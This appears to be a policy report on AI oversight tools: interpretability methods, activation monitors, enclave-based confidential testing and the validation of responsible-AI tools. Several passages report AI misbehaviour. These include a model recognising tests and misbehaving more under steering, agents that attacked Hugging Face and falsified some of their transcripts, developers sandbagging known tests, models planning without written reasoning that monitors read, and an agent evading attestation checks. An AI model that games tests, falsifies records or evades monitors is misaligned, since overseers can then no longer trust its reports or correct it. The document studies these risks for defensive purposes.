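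Sparse autoencoders did better at finding things nobody was looking for. They helped researchers discover that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place, and they helped uncover a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda likewise says that sparse autoencoders are good for generating hypotheses, but that simpler methods beat them once researchers know which concept they want. The team decided that sparse autoencoders did not justify the effort the field was putting into them.

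That was a judgement about priorities, and work continued elsewhere. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool and presented a new version. In governance, they can help investigators, but a regulator could not use them to certify that a model lacks a dangerous tendency, because the dictionary of features they learn has unknown gaps.

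### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing is meant to show how a model's active features led to its answer, which a list of those features does not show. It examines one prompt at a time. Anthropic published the method in March 2025 in its online Transformer Circuits Thread, along with a study that applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researcher supplies a prompt and the model's response. The software builds a simplified replacement for the model out of features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, then draws a graph. Each point in the graph is an active feature, and each arrow shows how strongly one feature increased or reduced another.

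In one example, Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a path from features for Dallas, through features for Texas, to the answer "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers had to check it against the real one. When they swapped the real model's activity for Texas with activity for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step and had not just memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

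Such checks are more convincing than a plausible label, but Anthropic's researchers reported that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A graph also explains only one response, and the model may compute a similar answer differently when the wording changes. Agents are even harder to analyze, because they may write thousands of tokens and use many tools before they do anything worth investigating.

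### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's newer tools produce ordinary language, which people can read without first learning what each feature means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recreate the activation. Training rewards the pair when the distance

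‖*x* − reconstructor(verbaliser(*x*))‖²

is small. The idea is that a description from which the activation can be rebuilt must contain much of the information in it.

This provides a limited built-in check, because training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. It doesn't penalize a false sentence that the reconstructor ignores, and the two models could in principle develop a private code that looks like normal English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, for example about a user's occupation when the context implied it. They also confirmed their main findings with independent methods, as anyone relying on the tool should do.

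Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It helped to diagnose worrying behaviour and revealed cases in which the model's internal activity registered a test that its output did not mention. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool did better than those without it, and sometimes succeeded without seeing the data that had caused the misalignment.

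Reading activations this way takes a lot of compute because a full-sized language model has to write a passage about each one. Anthropic's Jacobian lens is a simpler method that uses a fixed matrix for each layer to turn an activation into a list of related words. The matrix comes from measuring how small changes in activations affect the model's later computation, averaged over many positions in text. Some positions give very noisy measurements, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, grouped similar activations and discarded the groups that produced poor results. In their tests, this version was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. They ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results that a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

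### Two laboratories change direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues were disappointed by their own progress and the field's, and found that most existing techniques worked poorly on large models, long reasoning and agents. They now choose a practical problem, find a task on which they can measure progress, and try the simplest method first.

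Their leading example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Henry's summary, the model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but it said in more than 80% of them that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers compared activations for prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The difference between them gives a direction, *v*, that represents the suspicion. They then changed the model's activations as it ran:

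*x*′ = *x* − α*v*

Here α sets the strength of the change. This kind of method is called steering. The model mentioned tests less often, and with some directions it misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios. Random directions had no such effect, so the researchers probably had not merely damaged the model.

Nanda and colleagues conclude that a direction from one pair of prompts worked as well as anything produced by years of work on sparse autoencoders. However, the misbehaviour rate they quote, roughly 8%, is near the top of the range. Most settings gave between 0% and 5%, and the previous model misbehaved about 11% of the time without steering. Anthropic thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and did not take the result as proof of scheming. The experiment still showed that a score of zero understated the model's tendency to misbehave.

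Anthropic announced a similar shift on December 3, 2026. Its team had long aimed to understand networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was growing demand for investigations into what had driven models' decisions, after several incidents in which AI agents attacked real systems.

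Another reason was that models' written reasoning, which developers monitor for signs of trouble, is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model can plan something harmful without writing it down, a monitor that reads only text will miss the plan, but one that reads activations might catch it.

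Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. A monitor that translates activations into text would be a poor primary safeguard, because the method can produce fluent descriptions that are partly wrong. Such a monitor can still flag cases worth investigating, but a lack of alarms is not a good reason to trust the model.

An unreliable monitor can still be useful if it fails in different cases from other monitors. Suppose a monitor of written reasoning misses 20% of harmful actions and an internal monitor misses 40%. If their failures are unrelated, both miss the same action 8% of the time. If the internal monitor fails in every case where the other does, adding it catches no more harmful actions. Providers therefore need to measure how much the failures overlap as well as how often each monitor fails.

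### The case for full understanding

Neither laboratory has shown that the original ambition is impossible. Nanda and colleagues call it one bet among several and do not want everyone to stop pursuing it, but they argue that an additional researcher would probably achieve more by working on a measurable safety problem.

The main argument for continuing this research is that practical tools work only when people know what to look for. A probe for cyberattacks will not reveal a dangerous tendency that no one has thought of. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that better interpretability could set bounds on the errors a model might make, which matters where a few mistakes would be very harmful. He adds that opacity is a legal obstacle to some uses. The law requires mortgage decisions to be explainable, for example, and a probe's score does not explain a decision.

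Interpretability faces technical obstacles. Sparse autoencoders copy a model's internal activity with errors that show no sign of disappearing, according to Nanda and colleagues. When a researcher disables one part of a model to see what it does, other parts compensate and hide the effect, which is known as self-repair. And an agent's behaviour depends on many rounds of writing and tool use, so even a complete account of one step would leave much unexplained.

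Goodfire's more optimistic essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, claims that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. If this is right, superposition is a much smaller problem than most of the field has assumed, and researchers may not need a separate dictionary of features. But Henry notes that, by Goodfire's own account, the figures come from preliminary audits, the one graph from a trillion-weight model shows a hand-picked slice, and full audits at that scale have not begun.

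The claim has attracted attention because it would change so much if true. It can be tested, because both models that Goodfire names, Qwen3-32B and Kimi K3, have public weights. Such a test would be much better evidence than commercial interest in the company. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work of Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata.

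It seems sensible for funders to support a few ambitious projects and judge them, as Nanda and colleagues suggest, by whether they help with real tasks. Regulators should not write rules that assume these projects will succeed.

### Who can read the activations

All these tools need access to a model's activations, which outsiders rarely have. Developers of proprietary models normally give customers only the output, so a university cannot run a probe on the latest Claude or GPT. It can study an open-weight model as closely as its computers allow, but few outside groups can afford to run one as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights.

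For example, the evaluation organisation METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Henry reports that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' writing. The agents had looked for ways to alter those transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the ones it evaluated. It could not rule out that it had missed more skilful falsifications.

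Activations would have been valuable evidence because they are harder for an agent to edit than a transcript. But METR could not even send new questions to the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. Existing interpretability tools might not have been good enough anyway, since they handle long runs by many agents badly.

Developers could prepare for incidents by recording some of their agents' internal activity. Saving every activation is impractical because each token produces thousands of numbers at every layer, but the scores of a few dozen probes would take little space. These scores would give investigators evidence that does not depend on what the agents wrote, though they would cover only the properties the probes measure.

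Outsiders can also run a smaller open-weight model on the same inputs and read its activations instead, as Henry suggests. This may show that an input was suspicious, but not how the proprietary model processed it. To study the proprietary model itself, outsiders need secure access to its activations or must rely on the developer's analysis.

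## Confidential testing: letting outsiders examine a model without seeing its secrets

Testing a proprietary model requires putting the test questions and the model on the same computer. A developer who owns that computer can read the questions, and a tester who owns it can copy the weights. Confidential testing puts both inside a secure enclave so that neither side sees the other's secrets. It has worked with a commercial model, but only for simple question-and-answer tests, and the testers had to trust the developer more than the design intends.

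### What each side wants to hide

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem. Let *Pₒ* be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and *Rₜ* the information that the tester needs from the owner. *Pₜ* and *Rₒ* are the same with the roles reversed. The problem exists when

*Pₒ* ∩ *Rₜ* ≠ ∅ and *Pₜ* ∩ *Rₒ* ≠ ∅,

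which means that each side needs something the other wants to hide. A tester may need activations, which could help someone reconstruct the model. The owner may want assurance that the tester is staying within agreed limits, and the obvious way to get it is to watch the questions.

Testers have two reasons to keep their questions secret. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks may contain dangerous information, and any question becomes less useful as a test once a model has trained on it. *Double Blind Evals* cites evidence that test questions commonly leak into training data. Xu and colleagues found strong signs of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models they examined, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that leaks raise scores, especially in larger models.

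Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions in a 1,000-question test without having seen them before, but has memorised the answers to 200 of them. It gets those 200 right, plus 60% of the other 800, for a score of 68%. Someone who sees only the score can't tell that memorisation added eight percentage points.

Leaked questions can do more damage in a safety test. A developer that knows the questions could train its model to refuse those exact requests but still answer similar ones. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that a developer could train a model to do badly on known tasks to hide a dangerous ability. Volkswagen did something similar with software that recognised an official emissions test from clues such as steering position and speed, then changed how the car's emission controls worked. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI developer would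 not need to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

Leaks can also be accidental. Most outside testers send their questions through an interface on the developer's servers, where the questions arrive as readable text. A log that someone forgets to delete may end up in the next model's training data. Some developers promise certain customers that they will keep no logs, but outsiders may have no way to check. A contract helps testers only after they discover a breach, which is hard to do when they cannot inspect the training data.

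The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, deal with this by keeping two sets of hidden questions. They use a "semi-private" set for models accessed through commercial interfaces, accepting that it may leak, and keep the other fully private. OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the semi-private set.

Developers can inflate some scores even when the questions are secret. *Double Blind Evals* also cites a developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best result. A developer could do the same with an enclave if the developer received a score for each version, so testers also need to limit the number of attempts or publish every score.

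### A double-blind evaluation step by step

The pilots used PySyft, open-source software from OpenMined that manages uploads and approvals. A full evaluation has seven steps:

1. The developer supplies a mock interface, which accepts the same inputs as the real model but returns made-up answers. The tester uses it to write and debug the test code. If the real interface is a standard one, the parties can skip this step.
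2. One party rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. This party can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each party asks the enclave for an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that shows which software the enclave is running, and checks it.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The tester uploads the questions and the test code. Everything travels over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
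5. Each party reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved.
6. The enclave puts the questions to the model and releases the agreed results, ideally only totals such as the share of harmful answers. The parties decide beforehand who receives them.
7. The host shuts the enclave down, which destroys the key that encrypted its memory.

#### How attestation works

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key to encrypt that enclave's memory.

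The signed statement contains measurements of the software. Each measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. As the machine starts, each layer of software measures the next before handing over control, from the firmware up to the test program. The person checking the statement sends a random number that it must include, which stops a dishonest operator from reusing an old statement.

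The GPU needs its own check. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how an NVIDIA GPU signs a similar statement, which a verifier compares with reference values from NVIDIA. The CPU and GPU then establish a shared key and encrypt the data they exchange.

A fingerprint shows that the software is unchanged, but not what it does. With reproducible builds, the developers publish the source code and a way of compiling it that gives exactly the same file every time. A tester can then read the code, compile it and compare fingerprints, or ask someone else to do so. A substitution will be exposed if even one honest person gets a different fingerprint and reports it.

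#### Code that nobody wants to show

Step 5 is difficult when the code itself is a trade secret. A developer may not want a tester to see how its model runs, but hidden code could copy the questions and send them out.

The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code, while software checks that those parts call only functions on an approved list. The list includes arithmetic on large tables of numbers, for example, but no function that opens a network connection. The developer's secret is how it combines the functions, so the tester can know that the code is safe without learning how they are combined. This works only if every function in the hidden code is public. A developer that has written its own faster versions must replace them or ask the tester to trust them.

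#### Whom the parties must trust

Even with an enclave, both sides must trust the chip maker to protect its signing keys and to supply sound firmware, some of which is closed-source. They must also trust it not to collude with the cloud provider, since the two together could defeat the protection. The closed firmware is at least the same for every customer, so a cloud operator cannot alter it to target one tester.

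### The 2024 and 2026 pilots

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues timed the 2024 rehearsal between Britain's AI institute and Anthropic. The test ran GPT-2 on five rows of public biology data on a Microsoft cloud machine. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people's discussions and approvals took the other 96%. The total excludes any time each organisation spent getting permission to take part. The tester could also see the model's whole architecture, which was harmless with GPT-2 but would not be with a commercial model.

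The 2026 pilot protected real secrets while the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and then Singapore's AI safety institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI used questions that no model had processed before, taken from the reserve set of MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark. They covered subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm.

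*Double Blind Evals* discloses three ways the pilot fell short of the design. Gemini's code used proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. Outsiders could not reproduce the builds of the operating system, although its source code is open. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

The last of these matters most, because Google also owned the model and ran the cloud. The theory assumes a third-party cloud provider, but here the provider was the company AVERI wanted to hide the questions from. Their secrecy therefore depended partly on Google's honesty. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. That seems reasonable, because Google would have had to deliberately subvert its own system to read the questions, whereas with an ordinary interface they can leak through carelessness.

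AVERI's staff also decrypted and graded the individual answers, so more than totals left the enclave. The technical report doesn't give any scores or the number of prompts, so the pilot is evidence about the method but not about how safe Gemini is.

### How much an enclave slows a model

The reports on both pilots put the slowdown below 5%, but neither pilot measured it. The 2026 report takes the figure from a 2023 blog post by NVIDIA, which makes the chips. Newer measurements vary much more. Schambach and colleagues tested a small model on one GPU. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports a much larger test by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclaves.

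| Test | Weights in the model | Use | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schambach and colleagues | 8 billion | One request at a time | 62.8% |
| Schambach and colleagues | 8 billion | 64 requests at once | 35.0% |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | About 744 billion | Ordinary answers | 6.7% |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | About 744 billion | Answers while software reads activations | 33.4% |

The GPU calculates at almost full speed inside an enclave. Most of the delay comes from encrypting the data that passes between it and the CPU. A large model does more calculation for each message between the two, which probably explains much of the difference between the models.

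Reading activations creates more of this traffic. Serving software normally records the hundreds of GPU operations needed for one token and replays them with a single instruction. The replay skips the code that copies out activations, so the software has to turn replay off and send every operation separately.

The percentages also leave out part of the slowdown from reading activations, because they compare the same set-up with and without the enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma also report that a task took 0.445 seconds under normal conditions and 2.168 seconds with both the enclave and the activation reader, almost five times as long. Most of the increase came from turning off the replay, which slows the model even without an enclave. Developers could reduce this slowdown by turning off the replay only for the layers under study.

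These delays are tolerable for most tests. An evaluation that takes four hours instead of three costs a third more in GPU rental, but the extra hour is minor compared with weeks of negotiation.

### What the pilots did not attempt

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The largest models need many GPUs, often in several machines, and the protected system must include every machine and connection. Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal details of a model even if nobody can read the messages.

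Neither pilot gave testers access to activations. Pour Demain has shown that such access is possible by running an activation reader from AISI in an enclave with eight GPUs. The test used GLM-5.1, whose weights are public, so like the GPT-2 trial it involved no secret weights.

The hard part of testing a proprietary model this way would be deciding what may leave the enclave. Suppose a model has 744 billion weights of one byte each, and the tester may take out 100 megabytes of results. Even if those results consisted entirely of weights, the tester would get only about one part in 7,400 of the model. The limit makes stealing the weights impractical, but it does not protect small secrets. For example, the width of a layer is a single number, and anyone who receives a complete activation from that layer can find it by counting the entries.

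*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that gives testers useful signals about a model's internal activity without exposing its raw weights, along with a controlled way to release results. According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready for production, but the interface is only a design and still has to be built and tested.

Agents would be even harder to test because they may need to browse the web or attack a simulated company, while the double-blind design keeps questions secret by blocking hidden code from the network. A tester could put the whole simulation inside the enclave, but this would take more computing power and make the code review longer.

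*Double Blind Evals* speculates that attestation might help to contain such agents, because if a model altered its surroundings, the fingerprint would change and the machine would stop. The method the paper describes probably would not do this, because it measures software only as it loads. The paper warns that an administrator who can log in to an enclave could change its code after the chip has signed the statement. An agent that found a way to do the same would also escape the check. Stopping it would require continuous measurement or software that nobody can change while it runs.

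### Weaknesses of enclaves

Researchers have broken earlier enclaves in several ways, including side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing, and fault injection, which disturbs a chip until it makes an error the attacker can use. Trask and colleagues argue that finding these flaws helped CPU enclaves mature, but GPU enclaves were still in public testing when they wrote. Schambach and colleagues do not require their system to withstand side-channel attacks, although the software they build on reduces some side channels.

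Routine administration can also expose the data. Many companies manage their cloud machines with a program called Kubernetes. Schambach and colleagues note that its administrator can open a session inside a protected machine and read the data there, despite the enclave. They address this by giving the decryption keys only to the approved program, after checking its fingerprint, and by disabling the functions that copy out memory. These measures added no measurable delay.

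Enclaves also protect data better than they protect programs. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, notes that the processor must start with an unencrypted program. A developer can avoid this problem by starting a small public program that fetches the secret code from encrypted storage.

A sound enclave does not guarantee that the tested model is the one customers use. Attestation can show which files ran in the test, but a developer could upload a more cautious version than the one it sells. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that runs benchmarks inside enclaves and lets users verify that they are talking to a model that passed. To use this commercially, providers would have to serve customers from enclaves too, which the four large providers in Ansari's review do not yet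 offer through their ordinary interfaces.

### Simpler arrangements

Many evaluations don't need an enclave. If the questions are already public, only the developer has anything to hide, and an ordinary interface is enough. The main alternatives protect one side or depend on someone both sides trust:

| Arrangement | Who can see the questions | What the tester can see | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
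| Ordinary interface | Developer | Answers | The tester relies on promises about logs |
| Supervised interface to internals | Developer | Answers and selected activations | The developer must build and staff it |
| Work on the developer's premises | Usually the developer | Whatever the developer permits | Travel, escorts and staff time |
| Trusted intermediary | Intermediary | Agreed results | Both sides must accept the same intermediary |
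| Double-blind enclave | Tester only | Agreed results | Code review and technical set-up |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside testers get black-box access, which lets them send inputs and read outputs but not inspect the model's internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two deeper kinds of access. Grey-box access shows the tester some internal information, such as activations or the probabilities of possible next tokens. White-box access lets the tester inspect the whole system and retrain it.

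A supervised interface can provide part of this access while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can limit what each account may do, record every action and close the account when the test ends. Some information can still leak, such as the model's size, which a tester can work out from enough token probabilities. A supervised interface is probably the quickest way to give interpretability researchers more access, provided they accept that the developer can watch their work.

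On-site work suits material that is too sensitive to send anywhere. Other industries already use review rooms, escorts and background checks, and Charnock and colleagues think AI companies could do the same. METR and Redwood Research worked on site for their six-day investigation at OpenAI, though METR still did not get everything it wanted.

Neither arrangement helps if testers have too little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An enclave would not have given them more time, and setting one up would have used some of what they had.

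*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of outside testing, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after a test ends. An enclave protects best against theft of the model, but it does not stop a tester from learning how to get past the model's safeguards and later telling others.

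#### OpenMined's Dailymotion study

An earlier OpenMined project protected only one side's secrets. In 2023 OpenMined worked with the video platform Dailymotion and the Christchurch Call, a coalition against online extremism formed after the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand. Researchers wanted to know whether Dailymotion's algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* describes how the company put its viewing data on a secure server and gave the researchers made-up data of the same form. The researchers used the made-up data to write their analysis code, which Dailymotion approved and ran on the real data. The results they received showed that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote such videos.

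This arrangement avoided an extensive legal review because the researchers never saw the data. It also didn't need an enclave, since the researchers had nothing to keep secret. But they had to trust Dailymotion to upload complete and accurate data, and the company could have rejected any question it disliked.

#### The case against secret tests

Keeping tests secret from developers also has a drawback, because developers know their models better than anyone and can suggest better tests. After METR, then called ARC, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can provide much of this help by giving testers more information and access, and that independence is worth some duplicated work. A sensible compromise would be to discuss methods openly and keep only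 the questions secret, although knowing the methods can still help a developer prepare for the test.

### Turning pilots into a service

The cost of an ordinary service would depend more on staff time than on computing hardware. The reports on the pilots give no price, but *Double Blind Evals* identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, which matches the timings from 2024. Both would take less work if the parties could reuse them. Once a tester has approved a developer's code, it should need to review only the changes for the next model. Participants in both pilots wanted something like the padlock in a web browser, which lets people rely on a secure connection without reading the certificates behind it. Experts would have to agree on what such an indicator should check before it could save time.

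A cloud company with no stake in the result should preferably host the enclave. PySyft already allows this, and it would avoid the awkward situation in which Google ran the machine, owned the model and verified the attestation. Some developers would insist on hosting the enclave themselves, since they may object to sending their weights to a competitor's cloud. An outside organisation should then at least verify the attestation. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* suggests a pilot facility, which could also give small evaluation teams access to staff who know how to run enclaves.

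Standard interfaces would reduce the engineering work. Plain question-and-answer tests are nearly standardised already, because most language models accept text in similar ways. Tests of activations have no common format, so a tester would have to adapt its tools to each developer's model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists more routine problems that PySyft's developers also had to solve, such as connecting organisations without opening new holes in their firewalls and handling partners that update their software at different times.

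Developers also have to agree to take part. In OpenMined's projects so far, the owner could refuse any request. A better enclave would not change that, but it would weaken one reason for refusing, since a developer could no longer say that every outside test with secret questions would put its weights at risk. The objection is still reasonable for tests that use activations, because nobody has yet shown how much testers could learn about a proprietary model from the results that leave the enclave.

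## Whether the tools themselves have been shown to work

Attestation can prove that a test ran as agreed, but not that the test measures anything worth knowing. A tool is valid if it measures what its makers say it measures, and checking this is called validation. Few AI governance tools come with much evidence of validity, and some governments recommend methods that researchers have criticised for years.

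### What validation involves

A fully validated tool has known error rates, works outside the setting where its makers developed it, gives independent users the same result, and improves outcomes when people use it. A tool can fail any one of these criteria while meeting the others.

Suppose several companies use a fairness checklist, their reviewers fill it in consistently, and each company fixes some biased systems as a result. The checklist has done some good, but if nobody has re-examined the systems it cleared, nobody knows how often it misses bias, so a clean result is weak evidence that a system is fair.

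Google's simple probe for cyberattacks missed nearly every attack buried in a long prompt, even though its error rate on short prompts was known and it gave every user the same score.

Auditors using the same tool can disagree often even when their average accuracy is good. If two auditors each give the right pass-or-fail verdict on 80% of systems, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on only 68% (64% where both are right and 4% where both are wrong). For the other 32%, a company's result would depend on which auditor it hired.

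Some tools give inconsistent results. LIME, a popular method for explaining a single decision by a model, tries random variations of the input and fits a simple formula to the model's responses. Kaye and Dixon (2023), in *Risky Analysis*, a report for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, note that running LIME again on the same decision gives a different explanation. Reusing the same random numbers would make the explanations match without making them correct.

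A tool that passes all these checks may still change nothing. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of a child-abuse hotline in which staff given the same algorithmic output made different decisions. Even if a test correctly finds an algorithm fair, the decisions staff make with it may be unfair.

*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) distinguishes efficacy, which is whether a tool can work under ideal conditions, from effectiveness, which is whether using it causes the desired change in a real organisation. Most of the published evidence concerns neither efficacy nor effectiveness.

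### How much testing the tools have had

Kuehnert and colleagues searched 1,313 papers and earlier reviews and ended up with 226 tools for responsible AI, including software, questionnaires and detailed guides. They found evidence that the makers had checked usability or effectiveness for 82, or 36.3%. (The paper gives the remainder as 151, but 226 minus 82 is 144, which matches its own figure of 63.7%.)

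A hypothetical case study or a test of the code counted as validation, just as a real-world pilot did, so the share of tools with evidence from real use must be well below 36.3%. However, Kuehnert and colleagues looked only at each tool's own documentation, so they would have missed later tests by other people. They measured how consistently two reviewers labelled the tools' users and life-cycle stages, but gave no such figure for the validation label.

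Tests done after a tool is published can reveal problems. Model Cards, a widely used template for describing a model's purpose and performance, came with two hypothetical case studies. Kuehnert and colleagues cite later research that found the template's emphasis on accuracy leads people to overlook other harms. Those harms may matter more to affected communities, who are among the template's intended readers.

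Berman and colleagues examined fewer tools in more depth. They chose 27 for variety and read 37 publications about them. Most evaluations assessed whether people found the tool easy to use, typically through interviews or small laboratory sessions in which participants commented aloud as they worked. Few assessed whether the tool changed how a company develops AI. Although Berman and colleagues had tried to pick widely adopted tools, they found no evidence of use for seven of the 27.

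A usability test with one person and one dataset can't show whether a product team with a deadline would act on the result. Usability tests are still worth doing, because people have to be able to operate a tool to benefit from it.

### Where the tools are missing

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, collected 390 tools for auditing AI and held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners from 24 organisations. They sorted the tools by the stage of an audit in which people would use them:

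| Stage | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| Choosing and managing standards | 184 |
| Measuring and explaining a system's behaviour | 116 |
| Discovering harms | 43 |
| Collecting data independently | 42 |
| Campaigning for change | 13 |
| Getting access to models and data through their owners | 12 |
| Communicating the results | 2 |

The numbers add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve several stages.

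The largest category of tools is less useful than its size suggests, because it includes 75 statements of principle and similar documents, and only 8% of its tools contain code or data. One auditor at a civil society group asked, "What are we auditing for?" Ojewale and colleagues also cite a survey of 152 practitioners in which 62% used existing tools but only 7% followed a standard framework for the whole audit. Without a standard framework, two auditors using the same software can choose different data, groups and thresholds, and reach different verdicts.

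The shortages elsewhere limit what even an accurate tool can achieve. A fairness metric measures only harms that somebody has already named, so auditors need ways to hear from the people a system affects. They also need ways to get others to act on their findings. Kuehnert and colleagues found a similar imbalance among their 82 validated tools, of which 78.0% were for developers and 9.8% for affected communities. Only 26.8% covered monitoring after launch, which is when a tool's effect on outcomes would show.

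These counts are a rough guide to what auditors lack, because one good incident database can serve everyone and another statement of principles would add very little to the existing 75. The search ended in September 2023 and found mainly English-language tools from Western organisations. The interviews are better evidence of need, and they support the same conclusion. Practitioners struggled to involve affected people, get reliable data and apply consistent methods, despite the large number of tools available.

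### Criticised methods in official guidance

Kaye and Dixon reviewed 18 tools published by governments and international bodies. They found that seven mention, recommend or use at least one of three methods that researchers have criticised: LIME, a related method called SHAP, and fairness measures based on the American four-fifths rule for hiring.

SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs, using a formula that game theorists devised for sharing a team's winnings. In a model of California house prices, for example, the age of an area's houses might contribute −0.22 to a prediction and local income +0.92. These scores depend on which inputs the analyst chooses to divide the credit among. Kaye and Dixon cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately describe what the scores meant.

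VentureBeat overstated the result when it reported that more than a third of tools contained "faulty fixes". Chile's standard bidding terms are among the seven tools behind that figure because they mention LIME as a possible explanation tool. The GAO's accountability framework is included because it names AI Fairness 360, an IBM toolkit, as an example of guidance. One algorithm in that toolkit cites a 2015 paper that uses the four-fifths threshold. The case against Singapore's AI Verify is stronger because its software runs SHAP. The 38.9% measures how far these methods had spread through official documents by 2023, not how many of the tools give wrong answers.

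The catalogue kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, was the largest collection and had 15 entries featuring the criticised methods. Andrews reports in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* that Karine Perset, an OECD official, agreed with the concerns and said that the OECD could not vet every tool and did not endorse the ones it listed. A busy official could still easily take a listing as a recommendation.

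### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule compares the rates at which an employer selects applicants from different groups. If an employer hires 30% of the women who apply and 50% of the men, the ratio is

0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6.

This is below 0.8, so American enforcement agencies would generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection process disadvantages women.

The rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* of 1978, which federal agencies use when they examine hiring. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference may sometimes count as adverse impact, and a larger one may not. A low ratio only starts an inquiry. The employer can argue that the job requires the test, and investigators can ask whether a less discriminatory test would serve the same purpose.

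Many fairness toolkits keep the ratio and the threshold and drop the rest. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that this turns a rough guide for regulators into a false definition of discrimination. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, which take the number of applicants into account. The two approaches can disagree in either direction:

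| Women hired | Men hired | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.6 | Fails | About 65% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.6 | Fails | Less than one in a billion |
| 4,500 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 0.9 | Passes | Less than one in a billion |

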